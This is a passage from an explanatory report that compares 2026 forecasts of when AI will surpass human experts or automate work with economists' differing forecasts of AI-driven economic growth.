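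The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil forecast a longer wait in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | When they made the forecast | What AI would do | Forecast |
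|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Automate all work | Median of 2040 |
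| Experts in the institute's survey | April and May 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the survey | April and May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |

The survey's medians are conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century. The different wording can't fully explain the disagreement. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is harder than beating a very good professional in office jobs, yet the AI Futures Project expects it decades earlier. Some of the survey's participants may now expect earlier dates than they did in the spring, but that is unlikely to close the whole gap.

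None of these is a forecast of economic growth, and the few growth forecasts disagree just as strongly. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, which he compares with the 13% in Jones's fastest scenario for that year (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor, 2026). Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the full effect takes 30 years instead of five.

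Turning a forecast of AI capabilities into a forecast of growth requires a model of the economy. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output would become infinite in 2033 or earlier if AI replaces the best AI researchers and fully automates software research in 2027. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, this would happen in the late 2060s if the whole economy begins to automate like the computer industry in 2027. If some essential tasks always need people, it would never happen. An economist could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date for automated researchers and still agree with Moll and Imas about growth in the 2030s.
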